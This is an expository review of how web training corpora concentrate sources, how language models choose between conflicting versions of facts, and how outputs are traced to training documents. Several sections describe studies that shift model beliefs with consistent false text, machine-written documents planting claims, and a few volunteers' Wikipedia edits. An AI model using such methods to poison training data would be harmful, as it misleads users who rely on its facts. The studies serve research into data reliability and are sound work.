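Filters also change which subjects a corpus covers. Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages for educational value, selects a mix of topics and formats similar to the one that works best for MMLU, a widely used exam-style test. Compared with the unfiltered web, that mix has much more science and technology, and more history, health, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. Copying only the filter's proportions of topics and formats, without scoring individual pages, retained up to 84% of its benefit, so much of what the filter selects as quality is subject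 and genre. Wettig and colleagues did not measure sites, but it is fairly safe to infer that favouring encyclopaedic and academic prose also favours the limited number of sites that publish it.

C4 was built with a cruder filter, which dropped every page containing any word from a list of obscenities and other "bad" words. This cut the corpus from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. Dodge and colleagues recovered the discarded pages and found that the filter had disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about lesbian, gay and transgender people. No site gained a commanding share as a result, but some groups' accounts of themselves became rarer, a loss that measures of concentration by site would not show.

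### One encyclopaedia, rewritten millions of times

Developers increasingly use language models to turn existing text into new training text. More than half of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining, the stage after pretraining, are labeled "synthetic". They include 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 wrote from Wikipedia passages. Wikipedia made up 0.04% of the pretraining data but was the source for at least 3% of the midtraining data. Another 5.9% came from academic discussions on Reddit that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had turned into multiple-choice questions.

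Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent extended the method in *AFCS*. They noticed that a model asked to rewrite an article keeps the main points but drops minor names, exact dates and the rows of tables. Their system extracts each fact separately and checks it against the passage it came from. It then writes new text around the fact in four formats: a summary, a paraphrase, a continuation of the original passage, and a question with its answer. About 6.7 million Wikipedia articles yielded 312.7 million facts and 142 million pieces of synthetic text, or 21 pieces per article.

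The incentive to do this is strong. After further training on the new text, a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 correctly answered 29.8% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, up from 23.1%. It also did better than when it was trained on text that older rewriting methods produced from the same articles.

But all 142 million pieces have one origin. If a Wikipedia article has the wrong year for a battle, the error will pass the check against the source, because the source supports it, and may then appear in several formats and phrasings. The process can also add errors. When Wang and colleagues checked the facts extracted from 500 articles, 94.1% were correct. A reader who didn't know where the synthetic texts came from could easily mistake them for independent sources that agree.

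### Many sites, few origins

People were creating this illusion by copying text long before language models did. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama duplicated others. In The Pile, an earlier open corpus, the figure was over 60%, largely because its creators deliberately repeated sources they favoured.

Removing copies helps, but less than one might expect. The Olmo 3 team compared digital fingerprints of whole documents and found that 67% of their filtered web pages were exact copies. Some were the same page collected in different months, since the team had combined 104 crawls. The team then removed 23% of the remaining documents as near-copies, such as an article that several sites carry under different headers and footers. In all, deduplication reduced the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

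The team kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near-copies. If 200 newspapers print the same news-agency report, the corpus keeps one copy, counted under the domain of whichever paper the crawler reached last. Over thousands of reports, this spreads the agency's work across hundreds of newspapers' domains, so removing copies doesn't fix the overcounting that republished articles cause in search audits.

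Paraphrases are harder to detect because software that looks for near-copies compares the sequences of words in two documents and removes one only if most of the sequences match. It won't remove a travel site's page that takes the length of the Nile from a reference work and rewords it. Suppose 1,000 sites each have one passage on the river, and 200 passages derive from each of five reference works. The HHI is 0.001 when counted by site but 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 when counted by origin, so the effective number of sources falls from 1,000 to 5.

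Some developers remove duplicates and then repeat some of the remaining pages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a multilingual corpus whose developers removed near-copies but recorded how many each page had. They then included each remaining page between one and ten times, most often if it had a number of copies at which their quality filters had rejected the fewest pages. In French, pages with no copies and the most heavily copied pages were both of lower quality than average, so pages with an intermediate number of copies were repeated most. A text that a moderate number of sites had reproduced could therefore count up to ten times as much as one that nobody had copied. Whether a model becomes more likely to assert claims that appear more often in its training data is a separate question.

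One domain can also represent many authors, as YouTube did in the search audits. Blogspot.com, another of Common Crawl's most frequent domains, does too. Google's patent site, the largest site in C4 by tokens, republishes documents from patent offices around the world. More than a tenth of its patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English, and many of those are machine translations. Patents.com is also among C4's ten largest sites and probably carries many of the same documents. Counting domains therefore treats thousands of inventors as one source and may count some of their patents twice.

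### Specialist subjects and small languages

Sources can be spread evenly across the web as a whole and still be highly concentrated within any one part of it. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a corpus of German academic websites. Half the tokens from its web pages came from 37 hosts, and the eight largest hosts supplied 33.4% of the tokens from 4.5% of the documents. One host supplied 9.3% of the tokens from 0.09% of the documents, so its pages must have been about 100 times as long as the average. The corpus's PDFs were more evenly spread, with half their tokens coming from 162 hosts. A host is a network name, and one university may run several, so grouping hosts by institution could only make the corpus look more concentrated.

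The unit of counting also makes a large difference here. The eight largest hosts account for a third of the tokens, though they look unimportant when counted by documents. The token share matters because a model learns from every token. The C4 result holds for both units, but for many other corpora only one of the two figures is available.

Sources are most concentrated in small languages. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 1,320 of them, or about 70%, more than half the documents came from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. Only 1,226 of the 1,868 combinations have more than 100 documents, and only 203 have at least 10,000. So although the 1,320 make up about 70% of the combinations, they contain very little of FineWeb2's five billion documents.

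Penedo and colleagues give two explanations. Many languages have little text online, and the program that identified each page's language was trained, for some languages, almost entirely on the Bible, often the only clean text available. Such a program may recognise scripture but miss a local football report, so the true spread of sources could be somewhat wider than it appears in the corpus.

The pattern doesn't depend on that one program. In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) used a different language identifier, and most of the raw material they processed came from the Internet Archive instead of Common Crawl. Across 193 language varieties, they also found a diverse range of sites for large languages and more Wikipedia and religious text for small ones.

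Sources can also be concentrated across languages. Hundreds of languages have small corpora that consist largely of Bible translations, so the content hardly differs from one language to the next. A model that answers in such a language probably relies on much that it learned from English, which makes up nearly half of a typical month's crawl. Its answers would then inherit the concentration of the English sources, whatever the local corpus contains.

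Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 pages from C4, a dataset of English web text, were hosted and found that 51.3% were in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A page's host location is a poor guide to where it was written, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, but hosting alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

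### Who can still be crawled

Publishers increasingly restrict AI companies' crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) points out that these restrictions are uneven across the web, which can alter the balance of Common Crawl and the corpora built from it. If sites that pay for original reporting block crawlers more often than sites that summarise it, a corpus could keep nearly as many domains but lose many of its independent sources.

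In 2023, The New York Times, the most common site in C4, asked Common Crawl to remove 16 million articles. Stoltz and colleagues report that Common Crawl appeared to comply, but that an investigator for The Atlantic later found many of the articles still there. A removal request may take effect slowly or only in part, and it does not affect corpora that developers have already downloaded.

Copyright law also influences which sources developers can use. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a United States district court ruled that training on copyrighted books was fair use but that this did not justify using pirated copies. Stoltz and colleagues read the ruling to mean that buying the books would have avoided the problem. This gives developers a reason to buy text or license it from publishers. Licensing could make sources either less or more concentrated. A developer that licenses a newspaper's archive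 regains a source that blocking had removed. But large publishers are easier to negotiate with than thousands of small ones, and a developer that has paid for an archive has good reason to use it heavily.

Developers who avoid legal risk altogether end up with very different sources. Common Corpus is a collection of about two trillion tokens of openly licensed and public-domain text. *Common Corpus* (2025) compares it with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, an English corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and reports an overlap of less than 2% of pages and less than 1% of domain names. Developers could therefore train two models on almost entirely different sites. These figures don't measure shared origins, though, and many pages in FineWeb may well derive from an old public-domain encyclopaedia.

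### What the leading laboratories disclose

Nearly all these figures come from open corpora, but the companies behind the most widely used models publish much less about their training data. OpenAI published the mix of sources in GPT-3's training data in 2020. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it gave no details of how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. The accompanying document, as Stoltz and colleagues quote it, describes the training data as "trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". That description is too vague to work out what share came from Wikipedia, news or any single site.

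Outside researchers have tried to infer the proportions from a model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols in a sample of text, so the order of the merges shows which pairs were common. Because code, French and encyclopaedia articles have different common pairs, researchers can work out which mix of them best explains the order. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) applied this method to several commercial models. It estimated 57.5% code, 17.4% books, 12.7% web text, 5.1% academic writing and 3.7% Wikipedia for Anthropic's Claude, and 62.6% code, 27.3% web text and 0.2% Wikipedia for GPT-3.5.

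These estimates describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ greatly from the text used to train the model. For example, Olmo 3's developers adapted their tokenizer from the one OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anyone who used the method on Olmo 3 would therefore probably conclude that more than half of its training data was code, but code made up only 6.9% of its pretraining data. The method also estimates only the shares of broad categories, so it could not tell a corpus with one encyclopaedia from a corpus with fifty.

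Outsiders therefore cannot calculate source concentration for the leading commercial models. They would need to know each site's share of the data, how many times the model was trained on each source, and how much synthetic text was used and what it was made from. Open corpora are a reasonable guide to the crawled part of the data, because every developer crawls much the same web. They are a much poorer guide to licensed archives, purchased books and rewritten text, where a few sources can most easily gain a large share.

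## Which version does a model adopt when its sources disagree?

Researchers can study how a model handles conflicting sources without seeing a commercial system's training data. They write texts that contradict one another, train a model on them or put them in a prompt, and check which version it gives. The results support two accounts. A model may favor the version repeated most often, or it may also learn which kinds of text tend to be right and give them more weight. A model could favor a careful but rarely copied source over a widely repeated mistake only if it does some of this weighting.

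### From 80% of documents to nearly every reply

Suppose 80 of 100 documents on a question support version A, the other 20 support version B, and nothing in a document's wording shows in advance which version it will support. As with the Nile and the Amazon, the average training penalty is smallest when the model matches the split and gives A a probability of 0.8. The penalty is then 0.50, using natural logarithms. A model that gave A a probability of 0.99 would have an average penalty of 0.93, nearly all of it from the 20 documents that support B. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for treating the majority version as settled.

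The certainty comes from how a model turns probabilities into a reply. A program that always picks the most likely answer gives A in every reply, though only 80% of the documents give A. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 gives A in 94% of replies, and at 0.25 in 99.6%. Developers have a good reason to accept this. If a test marks each reply against one document drawn at random from the 100, always answering A scores 80%, whereas giving each answer as often as it appears in the documents scores only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

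A model that picks the most likely answer will adopt the most common version, even if most of its sources contradict it. This filters out scattered mistakes but amplifies copied ones. Suppose 40 documents give the right year for a battle and 60 give a wrong one. If all 60 copied the same reference work, the model will give the wrong year every time, though only 60% of the documents do. If the 60 instead contain 12 different wrong years, each in five documents, the right year is the most common answer and the model will always give it.

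Suppose 80% of documents support A and 20% support B, but B's sources are more credible, so each document supporting B counts for as much as *w* documents supporting A. The probability of A is then 80/(80 + 20*w*), and B becomes the more likely answer once *w* exceeds 4. Developers can impose such a weight by repeating a source, as OpenAI did when it gave Wikipedia passages 7.7 times the weight of ordinary web text in training GPT-3. Whether models also learn their own weights, and how large those are, is an open question.

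### How often a fact appears

Some of the best evidence on frequency comes from a model whose training corpus is public. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They took copies of the model saved at many points during pretraining and tested each copy on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. In the last copy, trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer.

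Kandpal and colleagues linked document counts to factual accuracy in 2023. Liu and colleagues show that the link forms early in training and isn't limited to English. The link was weak after 41 billion training tokens but strong after 125 billion. By 209 billion, the model could answer about 80% of the questions in English, and it improved little over the many tokens that followed.

The correlation of 0.93 is for groups of facts with similar document counts, and single facts are harder to predict. For each language, the researchers found the count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which classified 82% of facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been almost as accurate. In Catalan, the best cut-off classified only 63% of facts correctly,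 and the model recalled 384 facts whose counts fell below it.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of these surprises to transfer from English, mainly for kinds of fact that involve names. The fact appeared often in the model's English training data, and the model could produce it in Catalan. If that also happens with disputed facts, a speaker of a small language may get the version that prevails in English, even when documents in their own language support a different one.

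These counts don't measure disagreement, though. A document that mentions both the Nile and the longest river adds to the Nile's count even if it argues for the Amazon. The study shows that models recall frequent facts better, but researchers have to control both versions of a fact to find out what happens when they conflict.

### Mistakes that agree with one another

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. In some training sets the incorrect solutions contained random errors, and in others they all followed one false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*.

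When the false rule appeared as often as the true one, the models showed no preference for the truth. The correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability they gave to the two solutions, and about half of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the false solution was more likely in 72% of test pairs, and when 80% did, it was more likely in 90%. This comes close to the toy case, in which a model that matched the proportions perfectly would favour the false version every time.

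Models favoured correct solutions over random errors more than the ratio between them would predict. With one random error for each correct solution, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, compared with the 50% that counting alone predicts. In a similar experiment with four random errors for each correct solution, the correct solution received 36%, compared with a predicted 20%. Two experiments failed to support Krestnikov's suspicion that models favour whichever set of answers takes less information to describe. The outcome seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error from the problem.

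The pattern also appeared in ordinary prose. Krestnikov made consistent substitutions in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs favoured the original in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. In the mathematical experiments, the contrast between random and consistent errors held in models of up to 3 billion parameters, although the models resisted one false rule for reasons that remain unclear.

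Results from mathematics may overstate how well models favor correct answers, because a model can learn a rule that produces them. Isolated facts, such as the length of the Nile, don't follow from a rule, so the small advantage of truth over random error may not extend to them. The failure to favor truth over consistent errors probably does extend to them, and it matters more for concentrated sources, because pages that copy one reference work all repeat the same mistake.

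### Learning which texts to believe

Outside the laboratory, a correct page and an incorrect one usually differ in more than the disputed claim. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use such differences. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two contradictory sets of facts (birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer). Five texts in one style, such as newspaper prose, presented one set, and five in another, such as that of a novel, presented the other. The researchers trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the mixture and recorded to which version of each fact the model then assigned the higher probability.

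Both versions appeared equally often, so a model that relied only on frequency would choose each one half the time. Instead, the model preferred the newspaper version in 63.9% of comparisons with the novel and 60.7% with social media. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers, and the model preferred correctly spelled texts to misspelled ones in 59.5% of comparisons. The newspaper's advantage over the novel did not shrink when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching their style. In Pythia, another model family, larger models had a stronger preference for newspaper style over social media style.

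Li and colleagues explain this by how often a source agrees with other texts. What a newspaper reports tends to recur elsewhere in the training text, and what happens in a novel doesn't, so a model that gives more weight to newspaper prose will predict other texts better. To test this explanation, they attached invented newspaper names to the biographies. For some people, extra texts with no named source supported one group of newspapers over the other by nine to one. For the rest, each group's version appeared once, with no extra texts, and the model favoured the group that had been supported in the first set. When the extra texts were split five to five, it favoured neither group.

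The researchers also undid a preference the model had acquired in pretraining. It had favored newspaper style over novels, but this preference disappeared when both had equal backing and reversed when novels had nine times as much.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with a much larger model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no named source, which matched TechNews in a set proportion of cases. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. When the unsourced descriptions matched TechNews for 75% of the 40 chatbots, the model gave TechNews's version in 92% of its answers about the other 20. When they matched for 90% and 100%,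 the figures were 100% and 98%. When they matched the two outlets equally often, the model gave TechNews's version in 60% of its answers, which is fairly close to chance given the variation between runs.

The jump from 75% to 92% has the same cause as the jump from 80% to 100% in the toy case. If TechNews is more likely to be right about any new chatbot, its version is the most likely answer for every new chatbot. Winning almost every time is therefore only weak evidence that TechNews has a large weight. Each outlet had described each new chatbot once, and when the counts are tied, any *w* above 1 is enough for its version to win.

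In both of these experiments, the model was trained on the evidence about reliability and the disputed claims in the same run. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) split these into two stages in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They first trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking made-up names to famous people, along with questions and answers that confirmed some statements and contradicted others. One random string of letters marked the confirmed statements, and another marked the contradicted ones. They then trained the model on new statements with the same marks but no accompanying questions and answers. The model learned more from the statements with the reliable mark.

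The effect was small, but it held over 20 repetitions. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and increased with model size. In a more direct test, however, statements with a mark the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable mark, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why.

Models can learn something like a source's credibility, but they learn it from the source's agreement with other text rather than from its accuracy. This helps a careful specialist website that agrees with other sources on most things but correctly departs from them on one point. It also helps a reference work that hundreds of sites have copied. The copies repeat its mistakes and, by agreeing with it, make it look reliable even on subjects where nobody has copied it.

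### Overwriting what a model already knows

Developers often continue to train an existing model on newer text, which may contradict what the model learned before. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) simulated this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The new text covered 52 well-established facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck, in styles ranging from social media posts to academic prose. A set share of the text stated a plausible falsehood instead, such as that hockey players hit a ball.

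When 10% of the new text was false, the models gave the false version in 5% to 9% of replies. At 50%, they gave it in 27% to 33% of replies, and at 90% and 100%, in more than 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. According to the paper's abstract, more than 55% of replies flipped at every level from 50% upwards, but the detailed results show this only at 90% and 100%. Typically, a quarter to a third of replies matched neither version. Among the rest, the false version's share was roughly 10% at the 10% level and between a third and a half at the 50% level, so it stayed fairly close to its share of the new text.

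That is surprising, because the correct versions had presumably appeared many times in the models' original training. If all training text had equal influence, a little new text should hardly have changed the models' preferences, so recent text evidently has more influence. When all the new text was false, preferences began to shift after about 1,000 training steps, which is at most a million tokens. Preferences on individual facts tended to flip abruptly after a long period of stability, and they shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones.

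The experiment was harsher than a real update. The new text contained only these 52 facts, while in a commercial developer's data a false claim would be mixed in with billions of unrelated pages. The false versions also came in every style, including encyclopaedic and academic prose, so a model that had learned to discount casual writing would have had no advantage. Churina and colleagues did not test models above 7 billion parameters.

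*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports the same kind of influence in a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which was trained on machine-written documents that presented chosen claims as fact. When the researchers asked the original model to rate the documents, it rated those on many of the subjects as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its answers. A model can apparently learn what a text claims even if it can recognise, when asked, that the text is doubtful.

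### When the conflicting documents are in the prompt

With retrieval, the model's context contains the documents themselves, often with their sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that differed in one detail about a fictional person, place or organisation, such as a date of birth. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to different kinds of source.

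The models ranked sources similarly. Government agencies came first, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to prefer newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

The researchers then tested whether additional support for a social media version could outweigh a government table. They varied the number of users and the number of copies separately, so they could tell whether the models responded to more people supporting that version or to more text repeating it.

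| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named together above one copy | 6.2 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 points |

Adding a second source without a second copy of the claim made little difference, whereas a second copy from the same user reversed the preference for the government in every model. This is roughly the opposite of how evidence should be weighed, since an independent source adds information that a repeated copy doesn't. In terms of the toy case, one government table counted for less than two social media tables, so *w* was below 2, well short of the 4 that a minority of 20% needs.

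Asking the models to judge the sources and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to answer as if each table had appeared only once. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping most of the original preferences.

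The models in these tests had to pick an answer without reasoning first. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) let models answer freely and included some that reason step by step before answering. They generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of particular websites, labelled each with a matching web address, and told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives error rates for some of the combinations they tested.

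| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a 4chan post contains an answer | 90.5% | 99.5% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| *Britannica* and a 4chan post conflict | 18.3% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| *Britannica* and a Reddit post conflict | 40.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| Summary of *Britannica* and a 4chan post | 45.7% | 19.7% | 6.7% | 40.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, the two reasoning models in the table, almost always followed the encyclopaedia when it directly contradicted 4chan, an anonymous, unmoderated forum. They did much worse when only the forum post offered an answer. They should then have declined to answer, but o3 repeated the forum's claim almost every time. A summary counted as an error if a fact found only in the forum post had influenced it, as happened in 40.7% of o3's summaries. All the models could identify the better source when asked directly.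 Gemini sometimes noted in its reasoning that a document was fiction but later used a detail from it.

When a model answers a question about an obscure subject, it often has only one source, as in the top row. The answer then comes from that source, whatever the source's quality.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired real Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted a contradictory detail into each pair. GPT-4o failed on 28.8% of these questions and Gemini on 24%, more than on the invented documents. The two kinds of news article resemble each other more than an encyclopaedia entry resembles a forum post, which suggests that the models had relied partly on style. But most of Gemini's failures were "I don't know" answers, which it gave to 22% of the questions, and it very rarely gave the unreliable version. Whether abstaining is a failure depends on what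 people want from an assistant, but for a society worried about shared mistakes, it is much better than a confident error.

### Counting against credibility

None of the training experiments measured how many copies of a mistake it takes to outweigh one credible source. Those that found that models learn credibility kept the number of texts on each side equal, while those that varied the numbers gave the models no useful clue to credibility. Two copies were enough in a prompt with three tables, but that is poor evidence about training on a corpus with trillions of tokens.

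Credibility may also be harder to learn in real pretraining than in these experiments, which attached a name or mark to each disputed claim. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that models usually train on documents without a record of their source, so they have to rely mostly on style. Style distinguishes a newspaper from a forum, but not a careful newspaper from a careless one or an original report from a well-written copy. One remedy they suggest exploring is including web addresses in the training text.

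All the models in these studies are well behind today's leading systems. The evidence on size is mixed: learned preferences for formal text and reliable marks grew with size, but larger models within a family did no better on *The SMeL Test*. Reasoning helped more clearly, so current assistants probably handle an open contradiction between retrieved documents better than most of the models tested. It is less clear that reasoning helps with parametric knowledge. A model can compare two documents in its prompt, but it can't go back to the 80 and 20 documents that shaped its weights, and if one version has a probability of 99.6%, the other may never come up.

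Real disputes rarely separate the number of sources from their credibility as neatly as experiments do. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web text in some small languages, with the highest share in Uyghur. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) cites research reporting that models are more favourable to governments when they answer in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This would be expected if models favour the version that appears most often, since state outlets publish a great deal and independent outlets in those languages publish little. But state outlets also write in formal news prose, so a learned preference for that style would have the same effect.

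## Can a model's answers be traced to particular sources?

Training data attribution methods estimate which training documents support or caused a model's output. An encyclopaedia article that supports the answer "the Nile" didn't necessarily cause it, because the model might have given the same answer after training on hundreds of other pages. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call the search for supporting texts "corroborative attribution" and the study of how data shaped the model "contributive attribution". To find out whether a few sources dominate what models assert, researchers need contributive attribution, which is much harder.

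Researchers can match text against the corpus, compare gradients, or retrain the model without a source. Each method takes more compute than the one before it but gives stronger evidence about causes.

### Matching text

A researcher who has the training corpus can search it for passages that share words with an answer. A match shows that the model could have learned the answer from that passage, but it doesn't show whether the model did or where the passage originally came from.

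Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed from FineWeb-Edu every site that disallowed AI companies' crawlers as of January 2025. The share of documents that had a 50-token passage in common with a New York Times article fell by only about a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished the articles. Medical Xpress, a health news site, also had matches, but in its case the site had itself republished the matching text. OpenAI excluded Wikipedia from the training data for GPT-2, but *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that a small amount of Wikipedia's text was still included, possibly through sites that copy it.

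### How TrackStar works

Gradient methods are used to find documents that make a model more likely to give a particular answer. The gradient of a text is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, showing how fast the model's error on the text changes as that parameter increases. Training on a document *d* moves the parameters a small step against its gradient. With step size η, this changes the error *L* on a question and answer *q* by approximately −η ∇*L*(*q*)·∇*L*(*d*). If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, so training on the document reduces the error and makes the answer more likely.

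*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a tracing method that can search a whole pretraining corpus.

1. Compute the gradient for the question with its answer, and for every document in the corpus.
2. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, √*V*, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate.
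3. Multiply by a random matrix *P* that compresses billions of entries into 65,536 while roughly preserving the angles between gradients.
4. Multiply by *R*^(−1/2), a correction that reduces the weight of directions many texts share, including those that come from the wording of the question template.
5. Scale each result to length 1, take the dot product of the question with every document, and rank the documents.

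In symbols, *g* = *R*^(−1/2) *P* (∇*L*/√*V*), and the score is the dot product of *g*(*d*)/‖*g*(*d*)‖ and *g*(*q*)/‖*g*(*q*)‖.

Without the scaling in the last step, the method tended to return long, irrelevant documents. Suppose the model had two parameters, the question's gradient were (3, 4), and two documents had gradients of (6, 8) and (30, 0). The raw dot products are 50 and 90, so the second document would rank first only because its gradient is large. After scaling, the scores are 1 and 0.6, and the first document ranks first because its gradient points in the same direction as the question's.

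### Influential documents that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and searched all of the dataset's 365 million passages for the sources of 5,415 facts. They compared TrackStar, their gradient-based search method, with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. TrackStar's compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. To measure a retrieved passage's influence, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

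| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the right answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieved had two and a half times the effect on the model. In a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar retrieved also had a larger effect, raising the probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences already labelled as stating the fact.

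Many of the influential passages gave the model grounds for a guess. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. For the native language of a Dutch writer, the top passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam. Some results were plainly noise. For Cadillac's founding in Detroit, the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

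The gap narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, and more of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. It had not closed at 8 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far larger than those tested. Part of the gap may also come from the measurement. An extra step on a passage at the end of training measures the effect of training on that passage again, which can be very small if the model learned the fact from it long before. Chang and colleagues suspect this happens with very common facts.

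Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked TrackStar and two similar methods against retraining. They trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences behind each fact, then tested whether the methods could find those sentences. For facts that the model learned only when the sentences were present, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. TrackStar did best of the three on facts. These models were much smaller than Chang and colleagues', so their size may partly explain the result, but the result is still a reason not to treat a list of influential documents as a list of sources.

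### 125 edits by animal-welfare advocates

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, used these methods to ask whether a few volunteers had changed what language models learn. The volunteers, a group of advocates called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, had made 125 sourced edits to 115 Wikipedia pages, adding material on subjects such as restaurant chains' promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The researchers disclose that they belong to animal-welfare research organisations.

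They ran three experiments. In the first, they paired each of 36 sections that the group had edited with a section on another subject from the same page. TrackStar then ranked all 72 by their influence on Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open models. For 80 questions about animal welfare, edited sections made up 68% of the top five, against 50% expected by chance. For 90 other questions about the same companies and politicians, such as how many stores a supermarket has, edited sections made up 52%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

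The second experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, further trained on 236 documents, half of them the advocates' text and half random passages from Wikipedia. A method called MAGIC traced each document's effect back through this entire short training run. In each of five runs, with the documents in random order, the ten most influential documents for animal-welfare questions all came from the advocates. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten did.

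Finally, they trained one copy of the small model only on the advocates' text and another only on the random passages. They compared the copies' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On animal-welfare text, the first copy scored 8.4, which was 32% lower than the second copy's 12.4 and 29% lower than the original model's 11.9. On the random passages, the second copy did better, scoring 11.4 to the first copy's 16.1.

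The abstract describes the 32% as an improvement on held-out text, meaning text not used in training. But the methods section doesn't mention setting any text aside, and each model seems to have been tested on the same 118 passages it was trained on. Training on a text nearly always makes a model better at predicting it, so the figure may partly reflect memorisation.

The choice of controls also limits what the experiments can show. Random Wikipedia passages differ from the advocates' text in subject, so any competent writing about animal welfare would probably have beaten them. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they need animal-welfare text by other writers to separate the effect of these edits from that of the topic. The TrackStar experiment has better controls, since both sections come from the same page, but they still differ in topic. It also ranked only the 72 sections, not Llama's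 training corpus. TrackStar can score text Llama was never trained on, so a high rank doesn't show that Llama learned anything from the edits.

The experiments measured how well models predict text and did not test a chatbot's answers about hens. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this, but they still conclude that the edits have already changed how the leading models treat animal welfare. They estimate that the effect is only two to five times weaker in a full corpus than in their experiments, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and train on it several times.

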